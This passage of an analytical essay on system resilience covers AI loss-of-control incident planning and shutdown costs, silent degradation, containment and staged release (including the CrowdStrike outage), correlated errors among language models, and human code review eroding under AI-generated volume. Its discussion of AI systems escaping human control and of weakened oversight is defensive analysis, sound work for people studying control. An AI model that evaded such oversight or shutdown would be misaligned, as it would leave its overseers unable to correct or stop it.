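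*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies the argument to society as a whole. If AI systems escaped human control, officials might have to shut down data centres, cut networks or, in the most extreme case, switch off the power. This could interrupt supplies of food and medicine and endanger people on life support. Because officials who expected such harm might order a shutdown too late or not at all, Gruetzemacher argues that society must be able to survive one. The priorities would be food, medicines and backup power.

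A simple calculation shows how preparation can lead to an earlier decision. Suppose a shutdown costs $C$ and prevents damage of $D$ if the danger is real. It is worth ordering once the probability of real danger, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{D}$$

If a shutdown costs \$50 billion and would prevent \$500 billion in damage, officials should order it once the probability of that damage exceeds 10%. If backups reduced the cost of the shutdown to \$5 billion, the threshold would fall to 1%. Officials could then act on weaker evidence, though they would also order more shutdowns that turned out to be unnecessary.

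Gruetzemacher also wants automatic circuit breakers that disconnect AI systems if the breakers fail, and a limited "safe mode" for systems that come back online. Disconnection by default is safe only where people can manage without the AI system. In the hospital's fifth year, disconnection would cause the harm that the hospital needs to avoid. An AI company that pauses a training run, as some did in 2026, mainly delays its own work, but switching off a model that thousands of hospitals use would be a much harder decision. The framework is untested and leaves out how officials would detect a loss of control, which largely determines how long they would have to decide.

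### Wrong answers that arrive on time

A service can switch to a reduced mode only if something detects that full service is failing. Engineers commonly watch error rates, response times, queues and remaining capacity. In *silent degradation*, a service appears to respond normally but gives wrong answers, so these signals may not change.

Shelby gives the example of a lender that uses a model to score loan applications. The lender gradually attracts a new group of customers, and the scores become less accurate for them. The model still scores every application on time, so monitoring shows a healthy service and nobody switches to a fallback. Shelby compares this to "grey failure" in computer networks, where a component is neither fully working nor fully broken.

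*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems that combine AI models with other components, such as search tools. It classed 51% of the incidents as silent degradation. On average, silent failures took 4.2 days to detect, about 500 times as long as crashes, which took 12 minutes.

One of the systems answered questions by searching a company's documents. It converted documents and questions into lists of numbers and looked for close matches. A scheduled job began converting the documents with a new model while the system still used the old one for questions. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the system kept retrieving documents and writing fluent answers from them. Nobody investigated until nine days later, after a user complained.

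The averages are only a rough guide. Of the 150 reports, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects. The other 53 were anonymised reports from a small number of organisations, so outsiders cannot check them. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented cause that had affected users or alerted staff, so silent failures that nobody noticed are missing and the true average could be longer. One example in the paper is also doubtful. A tiny rounding error supposedly changed a threshold of 0.85 and made an equality check fail, but double-precision arithmetic treats the two numbers in the paper as identical. Still, a large gap is plausible, because users notice immediately when a service crashes but may believe a wrong answer.

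Engineers can look for silent degradation by regularly asking the service questions whose answers they know. If 5% of a normally reliable service's answers have become wrong, 59 such questions have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error, because the chance that all 59 answers are right is $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. At 20 questions an hour, that takes about three hours. The lender has a harder task, because it learns only months later which borrowers repay.

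Automatic quality checks can also help. In Paul and Nandy's experiments, these checks caught 73% of silent degradation and added a typical delay of 120 milliseconds. However, the researchers used a single test system and introduced the faults themselves.

### Borrowed capacity

Graceful degradation deals with shortages that designers have planned for, while Woods's theory of graceful extensibility covers surprises that go beyond the plan. Any unit, such as a hospital ward or a group of servers, can run out of ways to respond, which Woods calls *saturation*. The *risk of saturation* depends on how much capacity a unit has left relative to what it needs for current and coming events.

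This risk can rise much faster than the workload. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, if a unit is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, a new job waits on average for

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

times as long as a job takes to do. The wait is 4 job-lengths when the unit is 80% busy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A manager may think that going from 90% to 95% is a small change, but it more than doubles the wait.

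No unit can hold enough capacity for every surprise, so its survival depends on neighbours lending theirs in time. Woods describes groups that instead work at cross-purposes, each pursuing its own goals in ways that make it harder for the others to meet theirs. For example, a hospital ward that keeps its last free bed for its own next patient may leave an emergency patient waiting in a corridor.

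The request for help also has to come early. A fire commander who waits until another crew is definitely necessary will probably get it too late. If demand grows by $g$ units a minute and help takes $d$ minutes to arrive, a unit has to ask while its spare capacity is still at least

$$M = g\,d$$

Suppose an emergency call centre can handle 100 calls at once and has 70 in progress. The number is rising by 2 a minute, and staff at a neighbouring centre need 10 minutes to take over some of the calls. The first centre has to ask for help by the time it reaches 80 calls. If it waits until 90, it will be full for five minutes before help arrives.

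Woods calls the theory's ten propositions "proto-theorems", and they still need empirical testing. The evidence comes mainly from case studies of organisations that adapted or failed to adapt. These can show how lending works, but not how often it prevents a collapse.

### When demand rises in seconds

If the number of calls rose by 2 a second instead of 2 a minute, the call centre would be full after 15 seconds. If help still took ten minutes to arrive, the centre would need 1,200 spare places, twelve times its entire capacity. People cannot ask for help, judge the request and agree to it within 15 seconds, so only capacity that they have committed in advance can arrive in time. If software could transfer calls to the neighbouring centre within 5 seconds, the first centre would need only 10 spare places.

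Grid operators already lend each other capacity this way. Those in continental Europe jointly hold about 3,000 MW of reserve that responds automatically to changes in frequency and reaches full strength within 30 seconds. If a large power plant fails in one country, plants in others raise their output. Load shedding handles losses too large for the reserve.

Automatic lending takes away the lender's chance to refuse. A ward manager who gets a request for five nurses can see that a busy evening is coming and offer two, but software needs a limit that somebody has set beforehand. If the neighbouring call centre had 30 spare places and might soon need 10 for its own callers, it could safely lend 20. Without a limit, a surge in calls to the first centre could fill both centres.

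Lending also fails when everyone needs help at once. Ten call centres with 30 spare places each could together handle a surge of 300 calls at any one of them. But if a storm brought 40 extra calls to every centre, none would have places to lend, and 100 callers would have to wait. Waymo's remote assistants faced a similar problem when a power cut led many cars to request help at the same time. Unless somebody had already ranked the calls, the call centres would have only seconds to choose which callers wait.

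## How engineers limit the spread of a failure

The cap on how many places one call centre lends to another is a simple form of containment. Containment means building barriers into a system in advance so that a failure can reach only part of it. Unlike a fuse, which has to sense a fault before it acts, a fire-resistant wall slows a fire even if no person or instrument has detected it. Containment can therefore help against faults that nobody thought to measure and faults that spread faster than people can respond.

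### Compartments

AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cell-based architecture to a ship's hull divided into watertight compartments. In a cloud service, each compartment, or cell, is a separate copy of the service that handles some of the requests and shares no data with the other copies. If a service has ten cells and one fails, 90% of requests are unaffected, according to AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope*.

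Cells also help a system grow. Engineers can add cells instead of enlarging the existing ones, which keeps the load on each cell within a fixed limit, as AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* explains. They can test one cell at its maximum size and expect the next to behave similarly. But work can be hard to divide among cells, especially in services that store data.

A cell contains a failure only if the services that rely on it can keep working without it for a while. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* describes a failure on 30 July 2024. Kinesis, which carries large flows of data between programs, runs in cells. During a routine update, the management software of one cell gave a few machines a huge number of small tasks. These machines' status messages became so long that they arrived late and delayed messages from other machines.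 The software then classified healthy machines as faulty and moved their work elsewhere, which overloaded another component.

The other Kinesis cells kept working, but several AWS services, including one that stores customers' logs, depended on the failed cell and had problems for up to seven hours. Some customers' programs stopped because they were set to wait until each log entry had been delivered. Programs that could continue without waiting ran normally.

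Grid operators can also create compartments during an emergency by splitting a grid into islands. Each island has to balance its own supply and demand. A region that uses 1,000 MW and generates 900 MW can survive separation by disconnecting a tenth of its demand, but one that generates only 300 MW would have to disconnect 70%. The best place to split the grid is therefore where little power is flowing. In the Iberian blackout, separation from France protected the rest of Europe but came too late to keep the power on in the peninsula.

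Developers isolate AI agents under test for the same reason, and that isolation also depends on finding every connection to the outside.

### Limits on how much can change at once

Automatic repair can spread a failure if it acts on false readings, as it did in the Kinesis cell. A rate limit restricts how much it can change before people intervene. If software can change a share $c$ of the machines per minute and people need $d$ minutes to stop it, it can affect at most

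$$cd$$

of the machines. Software that may remove 1% of machines every ten minutes could remove no more than 5% in the 50 minutes that engineers might need to find the fault. Without a limit, it could remove all of them in seconds.

After the October 2025 outage, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity its load balancers can remove. A similar limit on moving tasks might have prevented the overload in the Kinesis cell, though AWS does not list one among the changes it made there.

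The limit also slows correct repairs. If 30% of the machines really had failed, the software in the example would need five hours to replace them. One compromise is to let the software replace a few machines quickly and require a person's approval to replace more.

### Staged release

People can spread a fault too, by installing a flawed change everywhere at once. In a staged release, a change goes first to a small group of users, called a canary group. Engineers check the results before extending the change to larger groups. Until then, everyone else is safe because the change hasn't reached them. A person or monitoring software must still notice the fault before the next stage.

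The size of the first group determines which faults it can reveal. If a fault affects a share $f$ of machines, the chance that at least one machine in a random group of $n$ shows it is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a fault affects one machine in a thousand, a first group of 1,000 machines has about a 63% chance of showing it, and a group of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. The first group also has to resemble the machines that get the change later. AWS had run the new Kinesis management software in many cells for months before it failed in a cell with an unusual mix of work.

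### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. The company updates this software, called a sensor, by releasing new versions of the program and by sending out small content files that define what the installed program looks for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a content file for Windows computers that was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

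CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch that had existed since February. The definition for this type of file listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. The new file required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list, in memory it could not validly read. Because part of the sensor runs in the core of the operating system, the invalid read crashed Windows itself.

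Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were broad because many of the 8.5 million belonged to organisations that run critical services, including airlines and hospitals.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This protected computers that came online later but did not repair those that already had the file on their disks. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so these machines could crash again at each restart, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that machines became stuck in such loops. The fix, according to GeekWire, was to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file. If this took ten minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would have taken about 1.4 million hours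 of work. About 99% of Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the release.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages. It tried them on its own computers and then gave them to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But content files skipped these stages. After several earlier files had worked, the company ran automatic checks on the new one and released it straight into general use.

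If a first stage had included one in every thousand of the computers that eventually crashed, about 8,500 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The fault appeared the next time Windows notified the sensor of a certain kind of communication between programs, so even a short wait before the next stage would probably have revealed it. The monitoring would have had to treat missing reports as a warning, because a computer that keeps crashing may be unable to send any.

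CrowdStrike has since added successive deployment groups for content files, with a waiting period after each, and its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* lists this work as complete. Customers can also control when and where they receive the files. These accounts come from the company that caused the outage, but it had little to gain from admitting that the files needed staged release.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic, had a similar gap. It released software gradually, but its configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds, and some of them caused widespread outages in late 2025, according to InfoQ (2026). Cloudflare says its teams could already release configuration changes gradually, but doing so took considerable effort and they did it inconsistently. It has since built a tool that makes gradual release and automatic rollback the default. Both companies had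 treated configuration changes as less dangerous than code changes, although either can make a program fail just as badly.

### Failures with a shared cause

CrowdStrike ran several checks before release, but they all missed the same fault. The program that validated content files was written on the mistaken assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, and the tests accepted anything in the last field. More checks based on the same assumption would also have missed the fault.

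The factor $\beta$, the share of failures that affect all units at once, shows how much this matters. If each of two units fails with probability $p$, the chance that both fail is approximately

$$P_{\text{both}} = \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The table uses units that each fail 1% of the time.

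| Arrangement | Chance that every unit fails |
|---|---|
| Two units, all failures independent | 0.01% |
| Two units, 10% of failures shared | 0.11% |
| Three units, 10% of failures shared | 0.10% |
| Two units, 1% of failures shared | 0.02% |

If a tenth of the failures in two redundant units come from a shared cause, both units are about eleven times as likely to fail together as they would be if they failed independently. Making the two units less alike reduces this risk far more than adding a third.

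### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tried to avoid shared faults by asking separate teams to write their own versions of the same program. In N-version programming, a computer runs several versions and accepts the majority's answer. The system should be extremely reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system without discussing the task with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and most of the others succeeded more than 99.9% of the time.

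Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same subtle geometry mistakes, such as overlooking one of two ways three points can lie on a line. Students from both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher could not explain them.

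Knight and Leveson's experiment used students and one small program, and some supporters of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused those critics of misdescribing their work. They had claimed only that the method could be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared failures.

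*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of them failed together in 429 of a million cases, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, a group of three would have failed less than once in the million cases, an improvement hundreds of times larger than the one observed.

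Ron and colleagues traced many shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had not blamed the specification for the ones they found. If Ron and colleagues are right, clarifying the specification could help more than writing another version of the program.

Two versions of a program can also be useful without a vote if the system has a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the results differed. This protects against any error in only one program, but not the same error in both.

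### When language models make the same mistakes

Using language models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points on the multiple-choice tests once the researchers accounted for other factors, so switching suppliers may do little to reduce shared errors.

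*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer.

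*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that some of this agreement comes from the questions. Models that otherwise have little in common can choose the same plausible wrong option. This helps explain the errors, but a vote between models that share a wrong answer will still be wrong.

For numerical estimates, a standard formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra models. If $N$ equally accurate models have errors with an average correlation of $r$, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

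$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.6 between different small models on most of its estimation tasks. At that level, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

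Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often they all fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs. No vote among these models could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems. The exact ratio is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems.

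A system that relies on a language model is likely to gain more protection from a different kind of safeguard, such as a spending limit, than from a second language model. The spending limit still caps the loss if both models accept the same fraudulent invoice.

### How much interconnection is best

Connected systems can absorb one another's overloads, and separating them completely would remove that benefit. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) looked for the best level of connection using a model based on piles of sand. Each node can hold a limited number of grains. When it receives too many, it topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too.

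One simulation used two networks of 2,000 nodes and varied the share of nodes with a link to the other network. As this share rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance of a cascade overloading more than half the nodes in a given network fell by about 70%, because the other network usually absorbed the extra load. Beyond that level, large cascades became more common again, because load could return more easily from the other network and each new link increased the total load that the networks carried.

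Links in the sandpile model can also relieve a node, so some links are better than none, whereas in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues a node fails as soon as its partner does. Whether a real connection helps depends on whether it supplies spare capacity or something the other side cannot work without.

The best number of links also depends on whose losses count. As the researchers added links, small cascades became more common and the largest cascades across both networks grew, even while each network became safer from its own large cascades. When one network had more capacity, it did best with links at about 30% of its nodes, while the other did best at about 5%. Two owners who each wanted to limit their own largest cascades would therefore disagree about how many links to build.

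Brummitt and colleagues found similar patterns using the layouts of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, which had only eight connections between them. Their model simulates sand rather than the physics of electricity, so the 7.5% is not a target for grid planners.

### What containment costs

Compartments need more spare capacity than one shared system. Suppose ten compartments each receive an average of 1,000 requests a second, with a standard deviation of about 100, and engineers add three standard deviations to each as a reserve. Together, the compartments need capacity for 13,000 requests a second. If the variations are independent, they partly cancel out in a shared system, which would need capacity for only about 10,950. The compartments therefore need about 19% more total capacity.

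Diversity costs even more, because writing several independent versions of a program multiplies the cost by roughly the number of versions (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026), although language models have made each version much cheaper. Knight and Leveson expected most projects to duplicate only their most critical functions.

When a security company takes a day to release an update in stages, some customers go without the new protection for that day. During an attack, this delay could do more harm than a small risk of a faulty update, so engineers may reasonably choose shorter waits between stages for urgent changes. Even a few minutes can reveal a fault that crashes computers immediately.

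A firm may also underinvest in containment because other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose staged release costs a software company \$10 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a worldwide outage from 2% to 0.2%. An outage would cost the company \$300 million and everyone else \$5 billion. On average, staging saves the company \$5.4 million a year, which is less than it costs, and saves everyone else \$90 million a year.

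Competition can make this worse, because customers can compare prices, features and the speed of updates more easily than they can see how far a failure would spread. A company that pays for more containment may lose customers to a cheaper or faster rival long before an outage shows the difference. Buyers could help by asking for evidence of staged release, and contracts or laws could make suppliers pay for more of the damage their failures cause. In the example, the company would save money by staging its releases if it had to cover just 6% of other people's losses.

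## How rapid growth uses up safety margins

Competition can also weaken a company's existing safeguards. A system's safety margin is the distance between normal operation and the point where people lose control of it. A growing organisation can use up this margin over months or years without anyone deciding to take more risk.

### Drift towards an unseen boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured an organisation's daily work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the work crosses the first, staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid overwork. Both habits tend to push the work towards the safety boundary.

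A company's accounts show when it is losing money, and staff complain when they have too much to do. The safety boundary gives no such regular signal. The blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains that nobody knows exactly where it is, so Rasmussen's diagram has a separate line for where people believe it is.

Having several safeguards can make the boundary even harder to see. Suppose a chemical tank has an alarm and an overflow pipe. If technicians stop testing the alarm, nothing happens, because the pipe would still prevent a spill. If another department later blocks the pipe to save on cleaning, nothing happens either. Each change was safe as long as the other safeguard worked, but the tank may now have no protection.

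Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People responsible for the ship's cargo, passengers, timetable and docking procedure had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. He argued that preventing the last mistake before such an accident would probably only delay it, because some other ordinary variation in people's work would set it off.

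The model has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate how close an organisation is to the boundary. Rasmussen also drew on accident investigations, which can't show how many organisations under the same pressure stayed safe.

A wider safety margin may not last, partly because people adapt to it. Rasmussen cites studies in which drivers adapted to anti-lock brakes in ways that offset the expected gain in safety. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a driver whose new brakes shorten it from 50 metres to 40 can use up the whole improvement by driving about 12% faster, and any crash would then happen at a higher speed.

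Safety campaigns can push back against the drift, but in Rasmussen's view only while they last. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. He thought this might even be safer than demanding a very wide margin, which tends to shrink unpredictably under pressure.

### Faster tools and more work

*Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) describes a related pattern, the "law of stretched systems". People use an improvement to do more work or do it faster, until the system is again running at its capacity. Woods credits the observation to several researchers, including Rasmussen. He quotes a study of the Gulf War, which found that when equipment was meant to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, commanders used it to demand more from its operators.

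A hypothetical hospital scanner takes 24 minutes per patient and handles 16 patients in an eight-hour day. It is busy 80% of the time, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 96 minutes. A new scanner takes 12 minutes per patient. If the hospital still scanned 16 patients a day, the wait would fall to 8 minutes. If managers raised the number to 36, the scanner would be busy 90% of the time and the wait would be 108 minutes. Scanning more than twice as many people would be a real benefit, but the hospital would have less spare scanner time for emergencies than it had with the old machine.

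"Law" is probably too strong a word, because managers can choose to keep part of an improvement as slack, and Woods does not measure how often they do. But someone has to defend that choice each time demand rises.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

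NASA had known about O-ring damage for years. Engineers tried fixes such as heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, the agency came to see the damage as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* says NASA waived its O-ring requirements instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. Engineers warned about low temperatures before Challenger's last launch but did not have enough data to persuade managers.

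In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". After a shuttle flight with damage, the next flight often had less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. They blamed some unusual damage on rare conditions that were unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected.

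NASA's reviewers confirmed these judgements. Reviewers at four levels examined the risks before each launch, but the senior ones relied on information from the project groups whose conclusions they were checking. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it inspected too rarely to notice the trend.

AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book, says she blamed the division of knowledge between separate groups and a culture that explained away unwelcome test results, as well as schedule pressure. In her account, staff believed they were flying safely because they had followed the rules. In Rasmussen's terms, each safe return changed where people thought the boundary was without moving the boundary itself.

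The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 38%. Even at 10% per flight, it would be about 8%.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although the nine flights of 1985 had already strained its resources. NASA had scheduled 15 flights for 1986, and its two crew simulators could support at most 12 to 15 a year. Retirements, hiring freezes and transfers were reducing its skilled staff. Many contract employees had worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious liquid oxygen incident less than five minutes before a planned lift-off in January 1986.

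NASA could have made its preparations more efficient, but flights had priority. Staff could improve their processes only in the time left over, so as flights became more frequent, they lost the time they needed to prepare for the higher rate.

### How much a capability grows between reviews

NASA's plan to go from nine flights a year to 24 in five years meant doubling the flight rate about every three and a half years. Some measures of AI capability double in months.

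If a capability doubles every $D$ months and people revise a safeguard every $R$ months, then between revisions the capability grows by a factor of

$$2^{R/D}$$

A capability that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 between yearly reviews, and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8. The hospital whose patient numbers rose by 5% a year took ten years to outgrow its surge plan by 63%, while a capability that doubles every four months grows that much in under three months.

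METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes one such measure. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for the task. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

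| Doubling time | Growth between yearly reviews | Growth between half-yearly reviews | Growth between quarterly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 4.1-fold | 2.0-fold |

The fastest rate is uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimated horizons for some recent models by up to 20%. It also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models had reached that level by the spring, so METR's figures can't show whether the fastest trend continued.

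The formula also assumes that each new safeguard fits the capability on the day it takes effect. If reviewers need six months to write and introduce a safeguard, it will be based on information that is six months old. With yearly reviews and a four-month doubling time, the next version will arrive 18 months after the reviewers studied the capability, which by then will have grown to about 23 times the level they studied. Detailed safety regulations can take far longer. Rasmussen cites an estimate that American regulators need six to ten years to develop adequate rules.

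How much harm a model can do also depends on what it has access to, how many copies are running and whether anyone can undo its mistakes, so a doubling in task length every few months does not mean that danger doubles too. A model that can do a full day's work may spend it writing harmless reports, while another can delete a company's database in a second. An agent that completes half of METR's test tasks may also do worse in a workplace where the instructions are unclear.

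Some safeguards barely depend on task length. A fixed spending limit, for example, holds whether an agent works for an hour or a week. The review interval matters more for a safeguard such as human checking, which people may have designed for work short enough to read in full. If an agent starts producing a week's work at a time, a checker who still has only half an hour will examine a much smaller share of it.

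### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

Software companies have already faced this problem. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reads before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer by using AI. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

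The company reached its target after ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. Only part of this came from AI, about a 1.46-fold increase in a stricter comparison that removes changes affecting the whole company. Conditions for trying AI tools were also unusually favourable, because the company didn't limit spending on them and many of its projects had started recently.

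Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so there were about nine times as many without human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

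The code did not visibly get worse, which is the best argument against alarm. The share of reverts, which programmers make to undo a change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the lost reviews had been catching many serious mistakes, one might expect both figures to rise. Perhaps the code did not need those reviews, or the automated reviewers caught the same mistakes.

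But in Rasmussen's model, a weakened safeguard can go unnoticed while others still work. Counting reverts is a limited test because programmers undo only the mistakes they find, and it misses security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain later. The company may also have used AI for its safer changes. He and colleagues conclude that they have evidence against a sudden fall in quality but cannot rule out hidden problems.

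The company could learn more by having experienced programmers closely examine 300 unreviewed changes chosen at random. If a reliable check found no serious flaws, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unreviewed changes had one. This would take much less work than reviewing everything and would measure the safety margin more directly than counting reverts.

Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without detectable AI help, the same share as in early 2024. The share for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. However, by June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and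 to 46% for the others. Reviewers may have commented less because they paid less attention or because the code was cleaner.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests combining human and AI work in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster than core members, although they presumably knew the project less well.

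Growth may also be changing how people review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Its interviews suggest that people use AI for reviewing because the number of pull requests is rising, though the survey can't prove the cause. This is a sensible response to a heavier workload, but if similar models write and check the code, the reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the author.

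### A safety policy under competition

A company can also change a safety limit openly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company intends to manage the risks of increasingly capable models, once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

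The company argued that a developer pausing alone may lose ground to rivals with weaker safeguards, in which case the pause makes nobody safer. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, covered the revision under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. The main objection is that the exception applies when competition is closest, which is also when a company is under most pressure to cut corners.

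Changing a safety policy is not necessarily drift. A promise offers little protection if no company would keep it, and regular risk reports might reveal problems that a simple threshold would miss. Vaughan's account of NASA suggests asking whether the company revised its limit because it had new evidence of safety or because the old limit had become a commercial burden. Competition may be a good reason to change a policy, but it is not evidence that the models are safer.

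### Adapting faster

More frequent reviews or slower growth can reduce how much a capability grows between reviews. If it doubles every four months and is reviewed yearly, it grows eightfold between reviews. According to the formula, reviewing every six months reduces this to 2.8-fold, and so does slowing growth to one doubling every eight months with yearly reviews. Different people have to make these two changes.

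In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for more effort on adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread. Controlling what developers build becomes harder as more of them gain the ability to build it, and restrictions also block useful applications. The measures they propose help people avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. If criminals can imitate a customer's voice, for example, police can make the fraud riskier to commit, banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and insurers can repay victims.

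The main advantage of adaptation is that it does not require every developer to cooperate, but institutions need time to adapt. If banks took 18 months to replace voice checks but cheap software that imitates voices spread within six months, customers would be exposed for a year. Some harm also can't be remedied, and attackers can adapt to the new defences.

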